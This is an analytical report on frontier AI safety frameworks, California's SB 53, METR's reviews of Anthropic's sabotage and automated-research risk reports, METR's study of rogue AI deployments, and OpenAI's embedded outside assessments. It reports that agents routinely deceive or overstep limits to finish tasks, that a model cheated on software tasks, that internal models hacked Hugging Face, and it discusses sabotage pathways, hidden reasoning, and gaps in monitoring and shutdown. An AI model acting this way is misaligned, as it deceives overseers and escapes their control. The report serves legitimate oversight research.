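Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a security standard, ASL-3, that was meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised the policy so that the standard no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders", employees who had or could get access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

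Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that outsiders could not tell, because Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant or how many employees could get access. In a company of 1,000 people, the exclusion might apply to 30 engineers or to 600. Greenblatt also pointed out that outside hackers often take over an employee's account. If many employees can access the weights, a company that isn't secure against those employees may not be secure against criminals either.

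People whose jobs involve the weights are much harder to stop than outsiders, so a mid-level standard might reasonably not cover them. Anthropic also made the change before relying on it. But the change came so close to the launch that a reader can't tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or found it could not meet the old standard.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which added regular risk reports. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, but it does not commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone. The new version also drops cyber operations from the threats Anthropic checks for, while OpenAI and Google still treat them as a main category.

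### How a company's framework became binding

In these three episodes the companies risked little more than their reputations. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Fortune, 2026) must publish a framework. A company with $400 million in revenue could train an identical model without publishing one.

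The law requires companies to address catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies decide which abilities count as dangerous and which safeguards to use. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as a flexible framework with requirements that companies can fill in. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

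Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies also write their own frameworks. Developers of the most powerful models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and the code controls more of the framework's contents than SB 53 does.

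Outside rules can put a harm back in scope. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, including political manipulation, from its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the California law and the EU code. That framework covers "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026).

The second document also separates what OpenAI promises from what the law requires. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. If only the compliance document is binding, a company can make its more ambitious promises in the other document without risking a fine. A California court might not accept that division, since the law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

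Under this kind of law, the wording of a framework sets the scope of the company's legal duty. A company that writes "we will pause training if a model reaches this level" can be fined if it continues, while one that writes "we may consider pausing" can comply just by discussing a pause. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

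### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

The first public test of SB 53 was an argument about one condition. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and running code. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated it as OpenAI's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

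The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required, and had therefore broken SB 53. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model lacked this ability.

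*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, as saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Both readings have support in the framework.

| Part of OpenAI's framework | What it contains | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability: safeguards | Requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | Midas Project |
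| High cyber capability: risk | Describes the danger of a model evading controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI |
| Long-range autonomy: response | Requires a misalignment report if the model has High capability in any tracked category | OpenAI |
| Arguments that safeguards are sufficient | Lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as a possible argument | Midas Project |

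Calvin is right that the requirement itself has no condition about autonomy. But if High cyber capability were always enough, the separate rule for autonomous models would be partly redundant, so the text is less clear than he suggests.

The last row is a stronger point against OpenAI. Under the framework, the company can argue in its report on safeguards, with evidence, that a model lacks autonomy. OpenAI instead used the lack of autonomy as the reason that no such report was necessary. The company told Nolan that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the model's lack of long-range autonomy, so someone did consider the question, but the public saw little of the evidence.

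The evidence was also thin. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its own cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one outside test, and another outside group found low rates of deception. OpenAI had classed the model as High for cyber because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation of the rules.

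OpenAI might have struggled to provide them. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. OpenAI said it would state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework.

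By July the dispute had moved up to the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. After OpenAI's internal models hacked Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that one of the models seemed to meet the definition of that level.

### Discretion in twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed how much the twelve companies had committed to. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

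Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have received 51%, so demanding criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later, so outsiders have nothing to check until the danger is close.

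The frameworks were weak on scope as well. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they left out certain kinds of risk. No company scored above 10% on searching for kinds of risk it had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, removed them. In July 2025, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

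The study scored companies' written frameworks, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a short framework. It also gave credit for having a threshold even if the threshold was too high to apply to any model. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. These limitations affect the ranking more than the finding about discretion, which readers can check because the researchers published the passages on which they based each score.

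Companies can defend some of this discretion, because nobody knows exactly which abilities the next models will have, and a rigid rule could force a company to guard against the wrong danger. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic. SB 53 uses the frameworks to help outsiders hold companies to account, but Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for companies to improve their own practice.

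### Putting SB 53 into practice

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how California should apply SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The title describes the law's approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while public bodies check what they say.

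The report says California still has to decide several matters of scope, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. It warns that early choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They will probably matter elsewhere too, since New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law requires an annual review of definitions such as "frontier model", which allows for some adjustment.

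The report also defends the law's modest start. Governments may fix bad rules in place if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. That is a reasonable purpose for a first law, but a company that decides a model or safeguard is out of scope may never produce that evidence. The Carnegie writers say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

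The Hugging Face hack exposed a gap of this kind. It did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, and the state learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted the duty to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that escaped its test environment but did neither might not be covered.

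On 18 November California's government released recommendations that would shift much of the rule-writing from companies to the state. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors. Under such a law, OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 from a baseline test by saying that it was not a frontier model, unless the state's standards made the same exception.

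## METR's reviews of Anthropic and its study of four AI companies

California's proposals would bring independent testers into AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a donor-funded organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI, already does such work under voluntary agreements. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published three reviews of risk assessments that Anthropic wrote, and one assessment of its own covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four documents addressed different questions but came from the same evaluator at around the same time, so their scopes can be compared unusually directly.

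| Document | Question | Object | Period | Access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Is Anthropic right that the risk of sabotage by its models is very low? | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and later models within a stated scope | Evidence mostly up to 20 August 2025 | Unredacted report, internal data, written answers, one staff interview | The risk is low |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | The same | Claude Opus 4.6, and similar later models | Anthropic's text of 3 March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | The risk is very low but not negligible; one main claim is uncertain |
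| Automated-research review, May 2026 | Is Anthropic right that the risk from AI automating research is very low? | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Report of February 2026, as it stood in April | Survey questions, an internal review, some internal monitoring results | Anthropic is right, but its evidence is inadequate |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Could AI agents start running without permission, and keep going? | Agents in use inside four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models and non-public information | Small deployments were plausible, highly robust ones were not |

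In March, METR judged the risk of catastrophe "very low" when it reviewed a text that Anthropic had sent it midway through the period covered by the Frontier Risk Report. METR therefore thought catastrophe very unlikely in the same weeks that it thought unauthorised AI agents were plausible.

### Reviewing Anthropic's case on sabotage

Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean misaligned autonomous action by an AI model that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic listed nine ways sabotage could happen in its 2025 pilot report. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, poison its successor's training data, or copy itself to outside computers.

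Anthropic argued that each of these pathways carried little risk, for three general reasons. It said Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next. The assessment did not cover harm that people might do with the model's help, such as making biological weapons. Anthropic called the document a risk report to stress that it was not claiming to have met a risk threshold set in advance.

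METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might have learned to keep simple misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The model might also recognise a test without writing that down. METR thought this was unlikely, and not a significant risk in a model with such limited ability.

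Anthropic also claimed that its conclusion would hold for other models within a stated scope, and METR agreed. Reviewers rarely endorse conclusions about models that don't exist yet, but doing so can work if the conditions are clear enough to check each new model against them. METR checked Opus 4.1 and found that it was within the scope. But METR relied on details that Anthropic had removed from the public version, so an outsider could not repeat the check.

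A conclusion that depends on a model's weaknesses also goes out of date as models improve. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). In the report for Opus 4.6, written in February 2026, Anthropic no longer included failure at tasks longer than tens of minutes among the general reasons for its conclusion. It relied more on tests of the model's goals and on its own security and monitoring.

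In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the conclusion but had two major disagreements with the reasoning. One concerned Anthropic's tests, which had found no sign of dangerous goals. That result is reassuring only if Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals, a claim for which METR rated its agreement "Uncertain" because it expected models to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on a set of long software tasks and suspected that other faults remained undetected.

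An invented example shows how METR could doubt this claim and still accept the conclusion. Suppose one model in 50 has dangerous goals and harmless models always pass the test. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.98), or about 0.2%. If models hide well enough that the test catches only 30%, the chance is 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.98), or about 1.4%. Passing is then much weaker evidence of safety, but the risk is still fairly low.

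METR's other major disagreement was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That public use is evidence about the model's abilities, but it is weaker evidence about most of the pathways, which concern what a model might do inside an AI company.

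Anthropic had also dropped a condition by 2026. Its 2025 conclusion applied to later models only if no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, since another developer might have weaker safeguards. METR called the omission a significant issue because it left Anthropic with a much weaker case that Claude would not sabotage research at other companies.

METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR (2026) recommends its review of the earlier version, which Anthropic wrote before seeing METR's criticisms. After Anthropic revised the text, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the minor issues was about the system boundary. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal deployment, so it had assumed that misaligned behaviour could not spread among outside users first and then reach the company.

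### The review of automated research

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers one section of a longer report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In that section, Anthropic was concerned that AI might take over research in fields where very fast progress would be dangerous. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It also argued that AI research would probably be among the first fields to be automated, so the model was not close to automating other dangerous fields either.

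The first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three people answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, though one of the five had not directly answered the question a second time. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers could only reduce the number of such answers.

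The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 15 remaining respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would have chosen that option and Anthropic would have reported the same result, even though 40% is far from "very low".

METR also objected to the other two steps. It argued that if AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but Anthropic had not argued that it was.

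METR (2026) wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. The claim and the standard of proof stayed the same, but METR's answer changed when it considered evidence beyond Anthropic's. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, so this was not a scope failure, but a reader of the February report had no good reason to believe that conclusion.

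The same survey's weakness had mattered less in the March review, where Anthropic could also rely on its tests of the model's goals and on its safeguards. The argument in the section on automated research rested almost entirely on the model's lack of ability.

METR's agreement did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of it since 24 February, according to the model's system card. So when the review came out in May, its "very low" rating applied to a model that was no longer the company's strongest.

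### METR's own study of four companies

In all three reviews, Anthropic chose the threats, the models and most of the evidence, and METR judged whether the argument was sound. Such a review can still be quite useful. In 2025, METR asked how much training had pressured Anthropic's models to change their chains of thought, which could teach the models to hide misaligned reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that its answer might be wrong and revised its report.

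But a reviewer works from the company's outline. METR rated each of Anthropic's nine pathways and agreed, in one line of a table, that low risk on all nine meant low risk of sabotage overall. Someone building the argument from scratch would have had to defend that list. A reviewer also relies on the company's facts. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much computing had gone into its newer models. To check the company's written answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

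METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It asked whether a company's own AI agents could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that keep working on their own when nobody has authorised them or knows about them, and how well that deployment could withstand attempts to stop it. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, with unedited chains of thought, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies' use of AI over a period instead of a single model at release.

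METR sorted what it learned into means, motive and opportunity. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.
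- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it was not fully reliable.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The argument was METR's own, but many of the facts came from the companies. METR could test a model itself, but it had to rely on what each company chose to tell it for most of what it knew about internal use. The exception was Anthropic, where a METR researcher had spent some weeks testing the monitoring from inside.

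### How "very low" and "plausible" can both be true

The March review covered Opus 4.6, while the Frontier Risk Report covered each company's most capable internal model, which at Anthropic may have been Mythos Preview. Even if both covered the same model, their verdicts would be compatible, because one is about a catastrophe and the other is about an early step towards one.

Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that agents start a small rogue deployment, a 1% chance that it survives the company's attempts to find and stop it, and a 5% chance that a surviving deployment causes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. An evaluator could reasonably call the rogue deployment plausible and the catastrophe very unlikely.

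METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. If their chance of survival rose to 50%, the result would be 1 in 400, even if agents tried no more often. A "very low" risk estimate from March was therefore a poor guide to the following autumn's models.

Someone who read only the March review might think that AI agents could not slip out of human control, and would learn nothing about models from Google, Meta or OpenAI. The Frontier Risk Report, read alone, might suggest that a catastrophe was close. A headline that accurately summarized one finding of the automated-research review could also mislead. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would leave out the criticism, and "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate" would suggest a danger that METR didn't believe in.

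### Sabotage without a rogue deployment

METR's Frontier Risk Report excludes indirect ways of undermining human control. Even an agent that runs only with permission could do harm, for instance by deliberately doing its assigned safety research badly or nudging a team towards a method that doesn't work.

There is a practical reason to study rogue deployments and leave out research sabotage, whether or not it influenced METR. A rogue deployment needs computers to run on, so a company can search for it and shut it down, and an evaluator can test whether agents can complete each step. An agent that sabotages research uses only the access the company gave it, and the result may look like an accidental error. A study of both might have reached no firm conclusion about either.

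However, the reassuring half of METR's verdict doesn't extend to AI that steers a team's choices. The agents' inability to survive an active investigation matters little if nothing has prompted the company to investigate, and in this case there is no deployment to shut down. Their weakness at strategy and stealth is somewhat reassuring, but steering a team's choices may require less of both than running a hidden operation. METR had raised this danger in October 2025, when it told Anthropic to pay more attention to AI steering the direction of safety work.

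The two sabotage reviews fill part of the gap, because several of Anthropic's pathways involve harm done in the course of permitted work.

| Threat | Claude models at Anthropic | Other companies' own models |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment | Both sabotage reviews and the Frontier Risk Report | Frontier Risk Report |
| Sabotage within permitted work | Both sabotage reviews | None of the four documents |

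The four documents leave open whether a model at Google, Meta or OpenAI could secretly sabotage its own company's safety research. Among Anthropic's models, METR had examined this question only for Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6.

### What the companies could remove

Anthropic redacted parts of its two sabotage reports to protect commercial secrets and prevent misuse. It showed METR the full text and asked whether the redactions were reasonable. METR thought they were, on balance. Of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, it would have described one differently and thought part of another could be public.

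Anthropic also checked METR's reviews for confidential information before publication, and made no changes in 2025. In 2026 it had the right to veto publication, which METR disclosed and said it hoped to end. METR reworded one minor criticism in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models, and cut nothing from the May review. Anthropic never used its veto, but the veto could still have influenced METR because both sides knew about it while METR was writing.

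None of the four companies had a right to approve the Frontier Risk Report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note.

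A company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. The report therefore covers only the four companies that stayed, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew. Outsiders have the same difficulty interpreting missing bias audits in New York. If companies with worse findings are more likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

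METR openly said that it agreed to these terms because it needs good relations with the companies to get access. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure. Readers can use these admissions to judge how far to trust the report, but they still can't tell what the missing details were.

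### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published another Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Its coverage date was 15 July, 30 days earlier, which is the longest gap Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows. Under the policy, a report describes the company's models and actions as they stood on the coverage date. Anthropic may include later events but doesn't promise to cover them completely. Between the two dates, Anthropic disclosed Claude's three break-ins, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported a further incident.

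Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company's assessment also covered Model 2, an internal model that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. An assessment that began only at public release would have missed this model. Anthropic was less confident about Model 2's abilities than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

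No METR review accompanied the higher rating. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. That report did contain a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that readers of the public version could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Neither condition depends on how high the risk is, so Anthropic can raise its estimate of sabotage risk without triggering a review. When a review takes place, the terms are better than those of METR's pilots, because reviewers may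 publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information.

An outside reviewer might have challenged the choice of threats. The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz found it odd that the report left out cyberattacks. He also objected that the misalignment chapter deals with AI that does harm on purpose, while the summer's incidents at OpenAI were mostly by-products of models pursuing other goals.

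Another disclosure shows how little METR's earlier agreement covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this gap as the most serious matter in the August report and says it lasted eleven months, until April 2026. All three of METR's reviews dealt with models from that period, but two were about sabotage and the third was about automated research. METR had stated in a footnote that it did not review Anthropic's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

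In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of the summer's incidents. METR would investigate what went wrong on particular occasions, which is a different task from checking the ratings in the August report.

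## Outside assessment of OpenAI after the 2026 incidents

Outside testers have usually examined OpenAI's models shortly before release, in final or near-final form. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 arose earlier, while the company was training, testing or internally using its models, a period that the EU's AI Act mostly excludes. METR's Frontier Risk Report had covered four weeks of internal use at OpenAI and three other companies. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and agreed to *embedded assessments*, in which staff from four outside groups would work inside the company with material that outsiders seldom see. The terms of these agreements largely determine what the groups can find and publish.

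### What testing before release could catch

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came from internal models that OpenAI was still testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Apollo bases its argument on three limits of such testing. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many dangers also depend on the controls around the model, for example, on whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

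Outside testing of the finished model almost certainly could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because an earlier version had already caused it by then. Outsiders may still have had some warning. METR had reported in May that agents routinely overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, and tests of models already on sale might have shown the same tendency. Those tests would not have shown whether OpenAI's test environment could contain such an agent.

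Pre-release tests did not usually cover that question, however good the tester. Apollo Research's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in its *Scheming research*, covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. A tester could assess all three correctly and still know nothing about the environment in which OpenAI ran its experiments.

OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during training) as well as the launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). AI developers gave outside testers anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and some reviewers had no access before release. A longer period lets testers design their own methods and repeat a test that went wrong, but it takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

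Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, because it wants to do embedded evaluations. Its argument also shows only that the old boundary was in the wrong place for this kind of incident. An assessor inside OpenAI that summer would still have needed to examine the right test environment and find its weakness before the agent did.

### Safety cases that begin in training

OpenAI has also moved some of its own checks earlier. In September 2026 it published guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which apply the safety case to a model that is still in training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November 2026 account of its controls, requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes partly answer the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers start their safety cases when the model is finished.

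The November account also covers containment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

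The 35 seconds start at the shutdown order, so an agent whose escape goes unnoticed for two hours has two hours and 35 seconds. The figure describes the shutdown system accurately but gives little idea of how long an escaped agent could run, because that also depends on how quickly monitoring detects the escape. This is one reason to want an outside opinion on OpenAI's monitors.

OpenAI writes these safety cases about its own models and presented the embedded assessments as a complement to them. Outsiders will see at least part of the material. Transluce may read safety case documentation during its assessment, and Apollo will test four claims that it thinks every developer must be able to make.

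### Four assessments and their subjects

OpenAI named the four groups on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints and records |
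| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task) | Six weeks, a handful of models, selected tests |

METR will study one training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. If METR finds little wrong, the result will be good evidence about this run but weaker evidence about the next one, which may use different tasks and rewards. OpenAI and METR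 have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its findings are meant primarily to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well improve OpenAI's models, but a reader looking for an independent verdict will probably learn more from the other three.

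*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 GovAI paper, recommends that embedded assessments cover at least model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls and permissions that limit what those agents can do. OpenAI's four assessments deal with alignment and monitoring, but none appears to focus mainly on security controls and permissions, which should have kept the agent away from Hugging Face. OpenAI uses its own models to test its containment, so containment may still lack an outside check.

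GovAI also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Transluce's assessment covers a single period of six weeks and Apollo's a single period of four months, so neither would include a problem that started after its period ended.

### Transluce's terms

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, sets out an agreement between OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and judge the scope and quality of the tests OpenAI uses to find misalignment after a model's main training.

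The people Transluce sends can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, and can read the models' unedited chains of thought. They can also read selected alignment tests and many transcripts from past training and test runs, and they may run some of their own tools and tests. OpenAI approves these people and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

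Transluce doesn't say who selected the alignment tests, which could matter more than how many there are. Suppose OpenAI has 20 such tests, and Transluce reads five and finds them all good. If someone picked the five at random and half of the 20 were poor, there would be only about a 1.6% chance of all five being good, so Transluce could be fairly confident that more than half of the 20 were good. If OpenAI picked its best five, the other 15 could all be poor.

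Transluce can request more material during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This right is among the most valuable terms in the agreement because readers can treat a refusal as evidence, for example if OpenAI refused to show seven further tests. But Transluce can request only material it knows about, and six weeks is a short time for newcomers to learn what a large company keeps.

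OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover almost anything Transluce learns through its access to OpenAI. Transluce keeps editorial control and may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but the report might still omit the evidence.

The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch 95% of deceptive answers from its released models but only 60% from an internal one. Transluce could publish only the 95% figure, and readers might reasonably assume the tests work that well on all of OpenAI's models. The Hugging Face attack involved internal models, so the withheld result would be the one most relevant to it. It is also unclear from the published terms whether Transluce could publish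 the 60% figure if OpenAI later released the model.

The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would see both figures because Transluce will give it the full, unredacted findings. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. This gives the committee a chance to act on findings that are not made public.

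Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing, equipment and desks, so Transluce has one less reason to soften its conclusions. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will need OpenAI's agreement for the deeper access it wants then, which may make it cautious now.

### Apollo's terms

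Apollo proposed the questions for its assessment before it announced the agreement. On 1 October 2026, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence in order to continue safely:

1. Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
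3. No model attempted it during internal use.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

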